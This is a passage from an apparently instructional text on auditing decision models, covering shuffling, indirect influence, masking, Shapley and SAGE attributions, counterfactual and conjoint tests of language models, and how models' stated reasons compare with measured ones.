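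Conditional shuffling needs a good model of how the features depend on one another. Fisher and colleagues note that an auditor can swap values between records that match on every other feature, but such matches are rare when there are many features or the features are continuous. Shuffling residuals avoids the need for matches by assuming that the residuals don't depend on the other features, an assumption that *Disentangled Feature Importance* calls restrictive in general. The method can still produce impossible values, as Borgonovo and colleagues show with two features that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. To prevent this, they convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale, shuffle the residuals there and convert back, which keeps every value within the range of the original data.

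A more basic problem is that conditional shuffling can hide real influence. Suppose a score is just a noisy copy of skill, with a noise variance of 0.1, and the records also include skill itself. Ordinary shuffling of the copy changes the score by a mean square of 2.2. Conditional shuffling changes it by only 0.2, because it preserves the part of the copy that skill predicts. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that conditional shuffling estimates the same quantity as refitting without the feature. Conditional shuffling therefore has the same trouble with overlapping features, and is closer to measuring incremental validity than influence.

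Measuring importance by conditional shuffling also fails to reveal the bookshelf's influence. Ewald and colleagues show that a feature has nonzero conditional importance only if it adds information about the outcome that the other features don't provide. A feature with no incremental validity therefore has zero conditional importance in every model, even one that uses only that feature. An auditor looking for excess influence should record the change in the model's output, whichever way they shuffle.

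### Influence through other features

A lender may remove race from its model's data but keep zip codes, which can reveal much of the same information in a segregated city. Shuffling race would have no effect on the model's decisions, because race is not one of its inputs. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, call this kind of influence through other features *indirect influence*. They measure it by removing information about a feature from all the other features and rerunning the model without retraining it.

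Suppose an auditor wants to remove the traces of group membership from income. The auditor ranks people by income within each group, then takes the median across groups of the incomes at each rank, such as the 30th percentile. That median replaces the income of everyone at that rank. If the middle income is $30,000 in one group and $50,000 in the other, the middle person in each group is assigned $40,000. People keep their rank within their own group, but no one can tell from income alone which group they belong to. After the auditor has done this for every feature, the fall in the model's accuracy is the indirect influence of group membership.

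Adler and colleagues tested the method on a simple decision tree that used only one feature, $A$, although the data also contained $B = 2A$ and $C = -A$. Scrambling $B$ or $C$ alone changed none of the tree's predictions, but removing all traces of either changed 47%, close to the 50% for $A$ itself. They also trained a decision tree on US census records in which a person's education appeared both as a category and as a number. Scrambling these columns separately changed 2% and 8% of the predictions, while removing all traces of either changed 35%.

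These percentages come from comparing the tree's new predictions with its original ones rather than with the true labels, so they measure change in output. Adler and colleagues found this useful for models that predict poorly. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, rankings based on accuracy were noisy, but those based on changed predictions were fairly consistent across three types of research model.

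The method adjusts one feature at a time, so it may not remove every trace. Two features might reveal a person's group only in combination, like the coins in the exclusive-or example. The influence it measures may also be entirely indirect, as with $B$ in the first tree, where changing $B$ alone would never alter a decision. A large indirect influence isn't necessarily excessive. If income predicts repayment and differs between groups, the decisions of even a lender that gives income exactly the right weight will show some indirect influence of group membership.

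### Decision-makers who cannot be queried

Auditors can't shuffle a judge's case files and ask for all the decisions again, so Vebman extends permutation importance to people by first estimating their decision rule from past records. The rule, $f(x_1, x_2)$, gives the average decision for cases with those features. The auditor shuffles $x_1$, applies the estimated rule to the altered cases and measures reliance on $x_1$ as the error between the rule's predictions and the actual decisions. With squared error, reliance can't fall below the error on the unshuffled records, and the two are equal exactly when $x_1$ makes no difference to the average decision once $x_2$ is known.

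Here $Y$ is the decision, not the outcome, so the formula measures how much the person's decisions depend on the feature, even though it uses error. To learn whether that dependence is warranted, an auditor would also need outcome data, such as whether released defendants returned to court.

The accuracy of the estimated rule depends on the records used to estimate it. If a university has never had an applicant with low exam scores and many hours of community service, its files can't show how it would treat one. Decision-makers may also act on information that nobody recorded. When records are missing, Vebman calculates upper and lower bounds on how much the decision-maker relies on each feature. In one simulation, 8,313 of 10,000 university applicants reported whether they were admitted. The bounds showed that the admissions officer relied more on race and on sex than on test scores, but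 they overlapped too much to rank race against sex. The true rule gave race twice the weight of sex, yet the officer relied more on sex, so weights alone don't determine how much a feature matters among actual applicants.

Vebman also studied how often US Supreme Court Justices interrupted the lawyers arguing before them. Of 21 Justices, 11 relied most on the lawyer's gender, 7 on whether they later voted for the lawyer's side, and 3 on the lawyer's experience. Some estimates were below the baseline, which is impossible for the true rule, so the fitted rules contained errors. The estimates for gender and voting were also very close for many Justices, so the ranking is tentative.

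Proprietary software can be equally inaccessible. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, using its scores in public records from Broward County, Florida. They fitted their own models to predict the scores, then calculated the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among all models that predicted the scores about equally well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these well-fitting models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

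### Masking images and text

Images and résumés have no columns to shuffle, so auditors usually use a form of ablation called *masking*, in which they cover a region of the image or remove a phrase and run the model again. What they choose to put in place of the masked content affects the result.

Suppose half of the applicants in a set of videos have a bookshelf behind them, and a bookshelf adds 1 point to the score. Painting a plain wall over every bookshelf lowers those applicants' scores by 1 point and leaves the others unchanged. Giving each applicant the background from a random video changes half of the scores by 1 point, some upward and some downward. Replacing a value with the average is harmless in a table of numbers, but in an image it may create another impossible case. Here, the average of all the backgrounds would include a half-transparent bookshelf that no real video contains.

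The same problem arises if an auditor puts a black rectangle over a hospital's marker on an X-ray. A model that has never seen such a rectangle may react to the rectangle itself, and the auditor could mistake this for the influence of the marker. Blurring may leave the marker recognizable. A generative model could fill the area with plausible tissue, but if it can infer the hospital from the rest of the image, it may redraw the marker. That would hide the marker's influence, as conditional shuffling does.

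In text, deleting a phrase also shortens the document and may leave a broken sentence. Replacing the phrase with a neutral one of the same length avoids both problems, but the change in score then reflects the replacement as well as the removed phrase. If a résumé mentions a university three times, deleting one mention may not change the score, so the auditor would have to remove all three together.

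Auditors can check for some of these effects by trying several fill-ins and masking something irrelevant for comparison. If a black rectangle over an empty corner of the X-ray changes as many diagnoses as one over the hospital's marker, the test has not shown that the marker matters.

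## What do Shapley attributions measure?

A feature's measured influence can depend on which other features the model still has, as with the résumé that mentions a university three times. *Shapley attribution* deals with this by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes. Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized a version for machine learning called SHAP, which has become a standard way to explain predictions.

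### Averaging over orders

Let $v(S)$ be the quantity to divide, such as the model's score, when the model has only the features in the set $S$. For each order $R$ in which the $d$ features could arrive, let $S_j^R$ be the features that arrive before feature $j$. The Shapley attribution of $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_j^R \cup \{j\}) - v(S_j^R)\big]$$

Three features have six possible orders. A given feature comes first in two of them, last in two, and in the middle in two, once after each of the others. The attributions always add up to the difference between $v$ with all the features and $v$ with none.

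*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual justification for Shapley's division, which is that no other division satisfies certain conditions. Features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never contributes gets nothing, and the attributions for a sum of two quantities equal the sums of their separate attributions. These conditions don't specify what $v$ should be. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that different choices of $v$ give very different results for the same model, so the uniqueness of the formula doesn't settle which numbers an auditor should use.

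The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a million with 20 features, so software usually samples the orders in which features are added. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this sampling, the choice of background data and the randomness of model training as reasons why explanations of the same case can differ.

### Dividing the score or the error

An auditor has to decide whether $v$ is the model's output or its error. In the running example, the score is $x + z$ and the outcome is $x + e$, where $x$ is skill and $z$ is the bookshelf. One applicant has $x = 1$ and $z = 2$, and the auditor replaces any absent feature with its mean of 0.

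| Features available | Score of this applicant | Mean squared error, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Skill only | 1 | 1 |
| Bookshelf only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

Adding skill raises this applicant's score by 1 and adding the bookshelf raises it by 2, whichever is added first, so their *output attributions* are 1 and 2. For any linear model with this fill-in, a feature's output attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

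The auditor chooses the comparison group used to calculate that mean. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a research model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex received much of the credit when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Similarly, the bookshelf's attribution would fall from 2 to 0 if the comparison group's average $z$ were 2, even though the model's weight on it would be unchanged.

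For *error attributions*, $v$ is the reduction in mean squared error relative to giving every applicant the average score, which has an error of 2. Skill lowers the error by 1 whether it is added first (from 2 to 1) or second (from 3 to 2). The bookshelf raises it by 1 in either order, so the attributions are +1 for skill and −1 for the bookshelf. They add up to zero, so this score has the same mean squared error as giving every applicant the average, even though its correlation with performance is 0.50.

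Comparing the two kinds of attribution shows that the bookshelf contributed twice as much as skill to this applicant's score but makes the scores less accurate across all applicants. An auditor with only the output attributions would correctly report that the bookshelf was the main reason for the high score, but couldn't tell whether it made the scores more or less accurate.

A feature can have excess influence without a negative error attribution, however. Let $b$ again be the model's weight on a feature and $\beta$ the best weight, with independent features of variance 1. The average squared output attribution is $b^2$, and the error attribution is

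$$\beta^2 - (\beta - b)^2 = b(2\beta - b)$$

The error attribution is negative only if the weight has the wrong sign or is more than twice the best weight. If the best weight $\beta$ is 0.6 and the model's weight $b$ is 1, the error attribution is +0.2, so the feature appears helpful although its weight is much too large. Dividing the error attribution by $b^2$ gives $2\beta/b - 1$, which an auditor can read like the ratio from shuffling. It is 1 for the best weight, and 0.2 here because the weight is too large. Neither ratio can show that the model should have used a feature it ignores.

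Error attributions can also mislead when they come from a single case. Suppose $e = 0$ for the applicant above, so the applicant's true performance is 1. Skill alone predicts this perfectly, while the full score of 3 has a squared error of 4. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of −2 for the bookshelf and −1 for skill. Skill looks harmful because, when skill is added second, the bookshelf has already made the score too high. Only an average over many applicants shows that skill helps.

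### SAGE and explanations of error

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls the population average of these error attributions *SAGE*, for Shapley additive global importance. SAGE removes a feature by averaging the model's predictions over possible values of that feature, then computes the error of the averaged prediction. Permutation importance instead computes an error for each shuffled case and averages the errors, which is why it gives the bookshelf 0 while SAGE gives −1.

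Covert and colleagues tested how well the sum of a method's scores for a set of features predicts the performance of a model retrained on that set. They drew several thousand feature sets for each of five datasets. SAGE was the best or close to the best on all five, but its lead over permutation importance was small. On bank marketing data, the correlations were 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance, and on credit data permutation importance was slightly ahead. These small differences are unsurprising because the research models were fitted to the outcome, and the methods should disagree most about models that were not.

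The benefit is clearer when the data contain an error. Covert and colleagues altered one feature at a time in the bank marketing model's test data, for example by recording call length in seconds instead of minutes. Accuracy fell, and they could identify the altered feature from the change in its SAGE value.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applied error attributions to a simulated hospital deployment, in which a model trained on one year of records predicted how long procedures would take over the next three years. Partway through, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the error attribution for one of the rooms changed sharply when it happened. The attributions also revealed a problem the researchers had not introduced. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the error at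 first, but became steadily less useful and eventually raised it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the related procedures took. The feature's predictive validity had changed while the model, whose weights were fixed, kept using it in the same way.

Output attributions can miss this kind of failure. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a mortality model on US health survey data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later years, converting body weight from kilograms to pounds in some of them. The output attributions for weight kept much the same shape after the conversion. The error attributions revealed many wrong predictions among people who had died. They didn't clearly reveal the conversion error among survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and so became more confident in predictions that were already correct. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also found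 that masking the features that added to the error in each case, those with positive error attributions, lowered the model's average error, which masking by output attribution could not do. The comparison is somewhat uneven because error attributions use the true outcome, which isn't known when the model makes a new prediction.

### Filling in absent features

Using the mean works in the running example because the score is linear and the features are independent. More generally, auditors average the model's output over many possible values of the absent features, and they can choose those values in two ways:

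$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The *interventional* (or marginal) version draws the absent features $X_{\bar S}$ from the whole population, whatever the known values $x_S$ are. The *conditional* (or observational) version draws them only from cases that match the known values. If an applicant has a doctorate and age is absent, the interventional version may fill in an age of 15, while the conditional version uses the ages of people with doctorates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

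Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the difference for a linear model with two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional output attribution of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = b_1\Big(x_1 - \frac{\rho\,x_2}{2}\Big) + b_2\,\frac{\rho\,x_1}{2}$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the model's weights. Suppose that a hiring model uses only schooling, with a weight of 1, and that schooling has a correlation of 0.6 with having a bookshelf. For an applicant who scores 2 on both, the conditional version gives 0.6 to the bookshelf and 1.4 to schooling. The interventional version gives 0 and 2. The model never uses the bookshelf, but knowing about the bookshelf helps to predict what the model will do.

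Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from the US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some and gave the other features less. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, and the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

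The same property can help an auditor find proxies. If a lending model uses zip code but not race, race has an interventional attribution of zero, as Covert and colleagues acknowledge. The conditional attribution can reveal the connection, much like the indirect influence that Adler and colleagues measured. But the conditional attribution doesn't show whether the model uses race itself or something correlated with it, so the auditor also needs the interventional result.

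Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and they offer a test of each. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features using both versions of the Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model that ranking puts first the features whose replacement changes the score most. The test measured their own model's predictions, so it doesn't show which changes would make borrowers more likely to repay.

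The other test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model did not use. The interventional version did about as well with a model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

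Conditional attributions are also hard to estimate. One obvious method is to average over the records that match the known values, but exact matches are rare, as with conditional shuffling. If every value in a person's record is unique, any one known feature identifies that person, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that all the features then get equal credit, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Auditors can accept near matches or model how the features depend on each other, but the results vary with the method. The interventional version avoids this difficulty but requires running the model on impossible cases, as ordinary shuffling does.

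### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues see problems with both versions, because the conditional version needs a model of how all the features are related and the interventional version relies on the audited model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful when the auditor uses it for the right question. Rozenfeld rejects the conditional version. He shows that with two correlated features, it gives the average of two causal stories, one in which the first feature affects the second and one in which the second affects the first, even if neither is true. This is a good reason to prefer the interventional version for measuring influence, which is causal within the model, but a much weaker one for measuring predictive validity, which doesn't require causation.

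Another objection is that adding a redundant feature changes the conditional attributions. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, $A$ and $B$, which both average zero, and both equal 1 for some applicant. Neither affects the expected score until the other is known, so each gets half the credit. If an exact copy of $B$ is added as a third feature, $A$ gets the credit in the two thirds of feature orders where it isn't first, and $B$ and its copy get one sixth each. The predictions haven't changed, but $A$'s share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Kumar and colleagues note that if $B$ were a sensitive attribute and the copy a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers. An auditor can avoid this by treating $B$ and its copy as a single feature, but must know which features to group, which is a matter of judgment when they only partly overlap.

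Kumar and colleagues also question whether dividing credit makes sense for models that aren't additive. If $A$ were 10 and $B$ were 0.1, their product would still be 1 and each would still get half, although one is far from its average and the other is close to it. The attributions also don't show what people should change. In another of their examples, the score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, and an attribution of +2. Raising $x$ further would lower the score, although the positive attribution might suggest that it would help. Rozenfeld's causal defense doesn't remove this problem, because the attribution compares the person with an average and doesn't measure the effect of a further change. An auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular change should make that change and run the model again.

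Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticize exact Shapley values even when features are independent. One of their small classifiers can be read as a hiring rule that accepts applicants for technical jobs if they pass a coding test, and all other applicants if they pass a writing test. A technical applicant who fails the coding test but passes the writing test is rejected. The writing test is irrelevant to this decision because the job type and coding result guarantee rejection, yet its Shapley value is 1/8 if all combinations of job type and test results are equally likely. For a technical applicant who passes both tests, the job type has a Shapley value of 0, although it belongs to one of the minimal sets of facts that guarantee acceptance.

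These values correctly measure how much each fact changes the chance of acceptance, averaged over what else might already be known. When nothing else is known, learning that an applicant passed the writing test raises the chance from 1/2 to 3/4, and the test's Shapley value averages that gain with the cases in which the test no longer matters. The job type gets 0 because it raises the chance by 1/4 when only the coding result is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only the writing result is known, and these contributions cancel. The objection therefore shows that one person's Shapley values shouldn't be read as a list of the facts that determined the decision. It is weaker against using them to measure influence across many people, since the job type has a value of −1/4 for the rejected applicant and an auditor who looked at both cases would see that the rule uses it. Huang and Marques-Silva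 also compared the SHAP software with exact values in 3,200 cases from small yes-or-no classifiers, and the software ranked all the features correctly in only 113 of them.

### Matching the version to the question

To measure influence, an auditor should use interventional output attributions. They need no outcome data and, when calculated exactly, are zero for any feature the model ignores. Conditional output attributions answer a separate question, which is how much information each feature carries about the model's predictions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a conditional measure that resembles SAGE but uses error calculated against the model's own output. In the running example, this measure would be 1 for both skill and the bookshelf. A narrow interval around the bookshelf's value would confirm that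 the bookshelf matters to the score but would provide no information about job performance.

Measuring predictive validity requires conditional error attributions, calculated for the best available predictor of the outcome rather than the audited model. Covert and colleagues show that, for an ideal predictor under squared error, a feature's SAGE value is how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome, averaged over all the sets of features that might already be known, so it can't be negative. SAGE values for the audited model instead measure how much each feature contributes to that model's accuracy, which depends on both the feature's validity and the model's weights.

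Even for an ideal predictor, SAGE doesn't measure incremental validity. If the records contain skill and an exact copy of it, each lowers the error by 1 on its own and by 0 once the other is known. SAGE averages these reductions and gives each feature 0.5, although each has an incremental validity of 0. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that SAGE gives features importance merely for being correlated with important ones, and that most features get some importance. To measure incremental validity, an auditor should use only the reduction in error when the feature is added to all the others. For an ideal predictor, refitting without the feature estimates the same quantity.

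The usual SHAP plot shows output attributions, which are calculated without using the outcome. If bookshelves did predict performance, so that the outcome was $x + z + e$, the plot would not change, but the bookshelf's error attribution would rise from −1 to +1. A plot of error attributions can't replace the SHAP plot, because a feature with exactly twice its best weight has an error attribution of zero but still changes people's scores. When features are correlated, measuring influence and measuring validity also require different ways of filling in absent features, because a feature that the model never uses must get zero for influence but must get credit for validity if it predicts the outcome.

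## What does changing one attribute at a time show?

In a *counterfactual test*, an auditor changes one attribute of a case, holds the rest fixed and records whether the model's decision changes.

### Correspondence experiments

Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. In 1969, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke tested for racial discrimination in England by sending employers pairs of letters from equally qualified invented applicants whose names suggested different backgrounds. According to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*, the two letters had to differ because identical ones would have made employers suspicious. Researchers therefore regularly swap the letters between the candidates so that a letter's style doesn't favor one group.

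Random assignment also isolates the effect of one attribute. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

Tests that change one attribute at a time are easy to run on software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real job postings. If each request starts a new session, an auditor can also submit the same résumé twice with only the name changed, which a human recruiter would notice.

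*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines the test formally. A pair consists of two inputs that differ only in one feature, and it is *responsive* if the model's predictions for the two inputs differ. The model's sensitivity to the feature is the share of all possible pairs that are responsive. If that share is 1%, an auditor needs about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one responsive pair.

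### Building the pairs

Résumés rarely state race or gender, so auditors have to change details that signal them. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district that, as far as they knew, did not use language models in hiring. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and replaced each applicant's college with one drawn at random from three similar Texas universities.

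They then asked the off-the-shelf models they were auditing to identify each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases. Without this check, an auditor who found no effect couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the applicant's race or had never inferred it from the name.

A name may also suggest social class or foreign origin, so auditors should use many names for each group and try other signals. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, signaled gender by changing pronouns, changing first names and adding phrases such as "male Director". They note that each signal may capture a slightly different aspect of the same bias.

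### Order, repetition and estimation

If the model compares several candidates in one request, the auditor has to vary their order. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five off-the-shelf models rank invented applicants four at a time. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group. If the auditors had listed one racial group first more often, they could have mistaken the effect of order for an effect of race.

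Language models can answer the same request differently each time. To allow for this, auditors run each case several times and average the results. Random variation doesn't bias the average change in decisions, but it inflates the share of pairs whose decisions differ. An auditor who reports that share should submit the same applications twice and report how often those decisions differ.

For yes-or-no decisions, let $M$ be 1 if the model accepts a case and 0 if it rejects it. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two versions of case $i$, the average change over $n$ pairs is

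$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M(x_i^+) - M(x_i^-)\big]$$

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model accepts only the $x^+$ version 60 times and only the $x^-$ version 30 times, and treats both versions alike in the other 910. The average change is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 4.9. If the auditor had used 1,000 unrelated applications for each version, with about half accepted, the interval would have been about −1.4 to 7.4. The paired interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation due to differences between applicants.

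The average can hide influence in both directions. If the counts were 45 and 45, the average change would be zero, even though the attribute might have altered up to 9% of the decisions. Auditors should therefore report both the average change and the percentage of decisions that changed.

Gaebler and colleagues produced 6,408 applications from 801 real ones. Versions of the same application are not independent evidence, so the researchers grouped them by original application when calculating their intervals.

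An auditor who finds no effect should also show that the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to their rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, but when the disparity was 0.10, the interval around their estimate included zero.

### What to hold fixed

Changing the zip code on a loan application has a different effect on the applicant's score than moving to that zip code. Suppose a lender's model deducts 5 points for a certain zip code and adds 1 point for every $1,000 of income, and that moving there would reduce a person's income by $10,000 because local jobs pay less. The move would lower the person's score by 15 points. Of these, 5 come from the *direct path* from zip code to score, and 10 come from the *indirect path* from zip code to income to score. A test that changes just the zip code measures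 only the 5 points from the direct path.

Comparing the average scores of people in two zip codes wouldn't necessarily give the 15. People with low incomes may choose one of the areas because housing is cheaper there, in which case the zip code didn't cause the difference in income. To estimate the indirect path, an auditor needs evidence about how moving affects people's incomes, which testing the model can't provide.

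The direct effect is usually the right one to compare with incremental validity, since both take income as given.

A language model may also infer information that the application leaves out. If the form doesn't mention income, the model may guess it from the zip code, and editing the zip code will then change the guess as well. Stating the income prevents this. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues make a similar point in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) about people who judge political candidates from lists of attributes. The usual experiments measure the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed, but not the effect it has by changing beliefs about the others. The paper proposes an additional experiment to learn what people infer from each attribute. The result of a counterfactual test therefore depends on what else the application states,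 and auditors should report what else it stated.

Group membership may still influence a model's decisions even if changing names has no effect. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed, and language models could still infer race and gender from what remained.

Auditors can also accidentally vary something other than the attribute they are testing. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, the two groups being compared had received different base applications. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used the same applications.

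### Edits made by generative models

Swapping a name is simple, but changing the tone of a cover letter means rewriting it. Auditors often have a language model do this, and it may change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in tests of reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected typos as well.

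They correct for this by rewriting the text twice. Suppose a positive tone adds 1 point to a text's score and correcting the typos adds 0.5. A negative text with typos scores 0, and its positive rewrite, without typos, scores 1.5. The difference of 1.5 overstates the effect of tone. If the model then rewrites the positive version to be negative, the typos stay corrected and the text scores 0.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 1, which is the true effect of tone.

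Comparing positive rewrites with negative ones works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score equally whatever the tone. If positive rewrites are always longer, for example, the comparison still mixes length with tone. Checking the rewrites helps, but *VoirDire* (2026) warns that a rewrite can pass the checks and still alter relevant content. Its analysis allows such errors if they are small relative to the intended change.

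Edited images carry the same risk. A generative model that removes a bookshelf from a video frame might also change the lighting or smooth the applicant's face. An auditor can limit these unintended changes by pasting only the edited region back into the original frame. The auditor can also have the generator redraw the bookshelf and compare that image with the one where the bookshelf was removed, so that both contain the generator's side effects.

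Neither precaution is enough for an attribute that affects the whole image. If a generator makes a chest X-ray look like an older patient's, it may add signs of disease that are more common in older people. If a diagnostic model then changes its answer, it may be responding correctly to those signs, so the auditor can't attribute the change to age alone.

### Randomizing many attributes at once

Testing attributes one by one is slow, and the result may depend on the other details of the case. In a *conjoint experiment*, the auditor randomizes many attributes at once, asks the model to choose among the resulting profiles, and fits a regression to the choices. Because the attributes vary independently, the regression can separate their effects.

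The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) used this design in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, where twelve off-the-shelf models each repeatedly chose one of five invented hotels. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 reduced it by 30.0 points. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points. A notice that management responds to reviews added 0.1 points, with an interval that excluded effects above 1.5 points.

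A common scale also lets auditors express one effect in terms of another. The $120 price increase put a hotel at a 30-point disadvantage, or 0.25 points per dollar. Hotels listed first had an advantage of about 2.9 points over the others, equivalent to a price cut of about $12 a night. That advantage is an average, and it varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points.

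Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, tested every combination of their chosen attributes. They paired 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used on the marketplace they studied, scored each pair three times. A regression explained 90% of the variance in the scores, so Gemini behaved much as if it were adding up weighted attributes.

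As Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, randomization breaks the correlations found among real applicants, so the profiles don't represent the people a model will judge. Suppose a bookshelf adds 10 points for applicants without a degree and nothing for the rest. The average effect is 5 points if half of the invented profiles have degrees, but 1 point among real applicants if 90% of them do. An auditor can correct for this by reweighting the profiles to match the real population.

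### Stated and measured reasons

Language models can also explain their choices, and measured weights can be used to check those explanations. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four families of off-the-shelf models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute, so each choice required a trade-off.

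For each topic, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate the weights and another 100 to test them. They presented every problem in four versions, using two attribute orders and swapping which option was labeled A and which B within each order, and ran each version three times. After each choice, they asked the model which attribute had mattered most.

They then fitted a logistic regression for each model and topic:

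$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's lead over B on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1 and safety 0.8, and that A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. Efficacy contributes 1 and safety −1.6. If the options tie on everything else and $\beta_0$ is zero, the total is −0.6 and $p$ is 35%. The regression therefore predicts B, with safety as the main reason.

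On the test problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The attribute the model named matched the one the regression identified only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a separate session to score how decisive each attribute was gave nearly the same match rate, 61.3%.

Some of these mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were close in size. The stated and measured reasons disagreed in 42% of cases where those contributions were most alike, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart. The regression is also only an approximation of the model, so Freedman and Toni checked it by ablation in three of their settings. In 314 cases where the stated and measured reasons differed, deleting the attribute measured as the reason changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for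 the attribute stated as the reason.

Other studies also find that stated reasons are informative but incomplete. In the hotel experiment, the rank correlation between how often a model mentioned an attribute and how much the attribute affected its choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. The models almost never mentioned list position, although it affected their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights, which the models couldn't guess from common sense. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights measured from their choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75.

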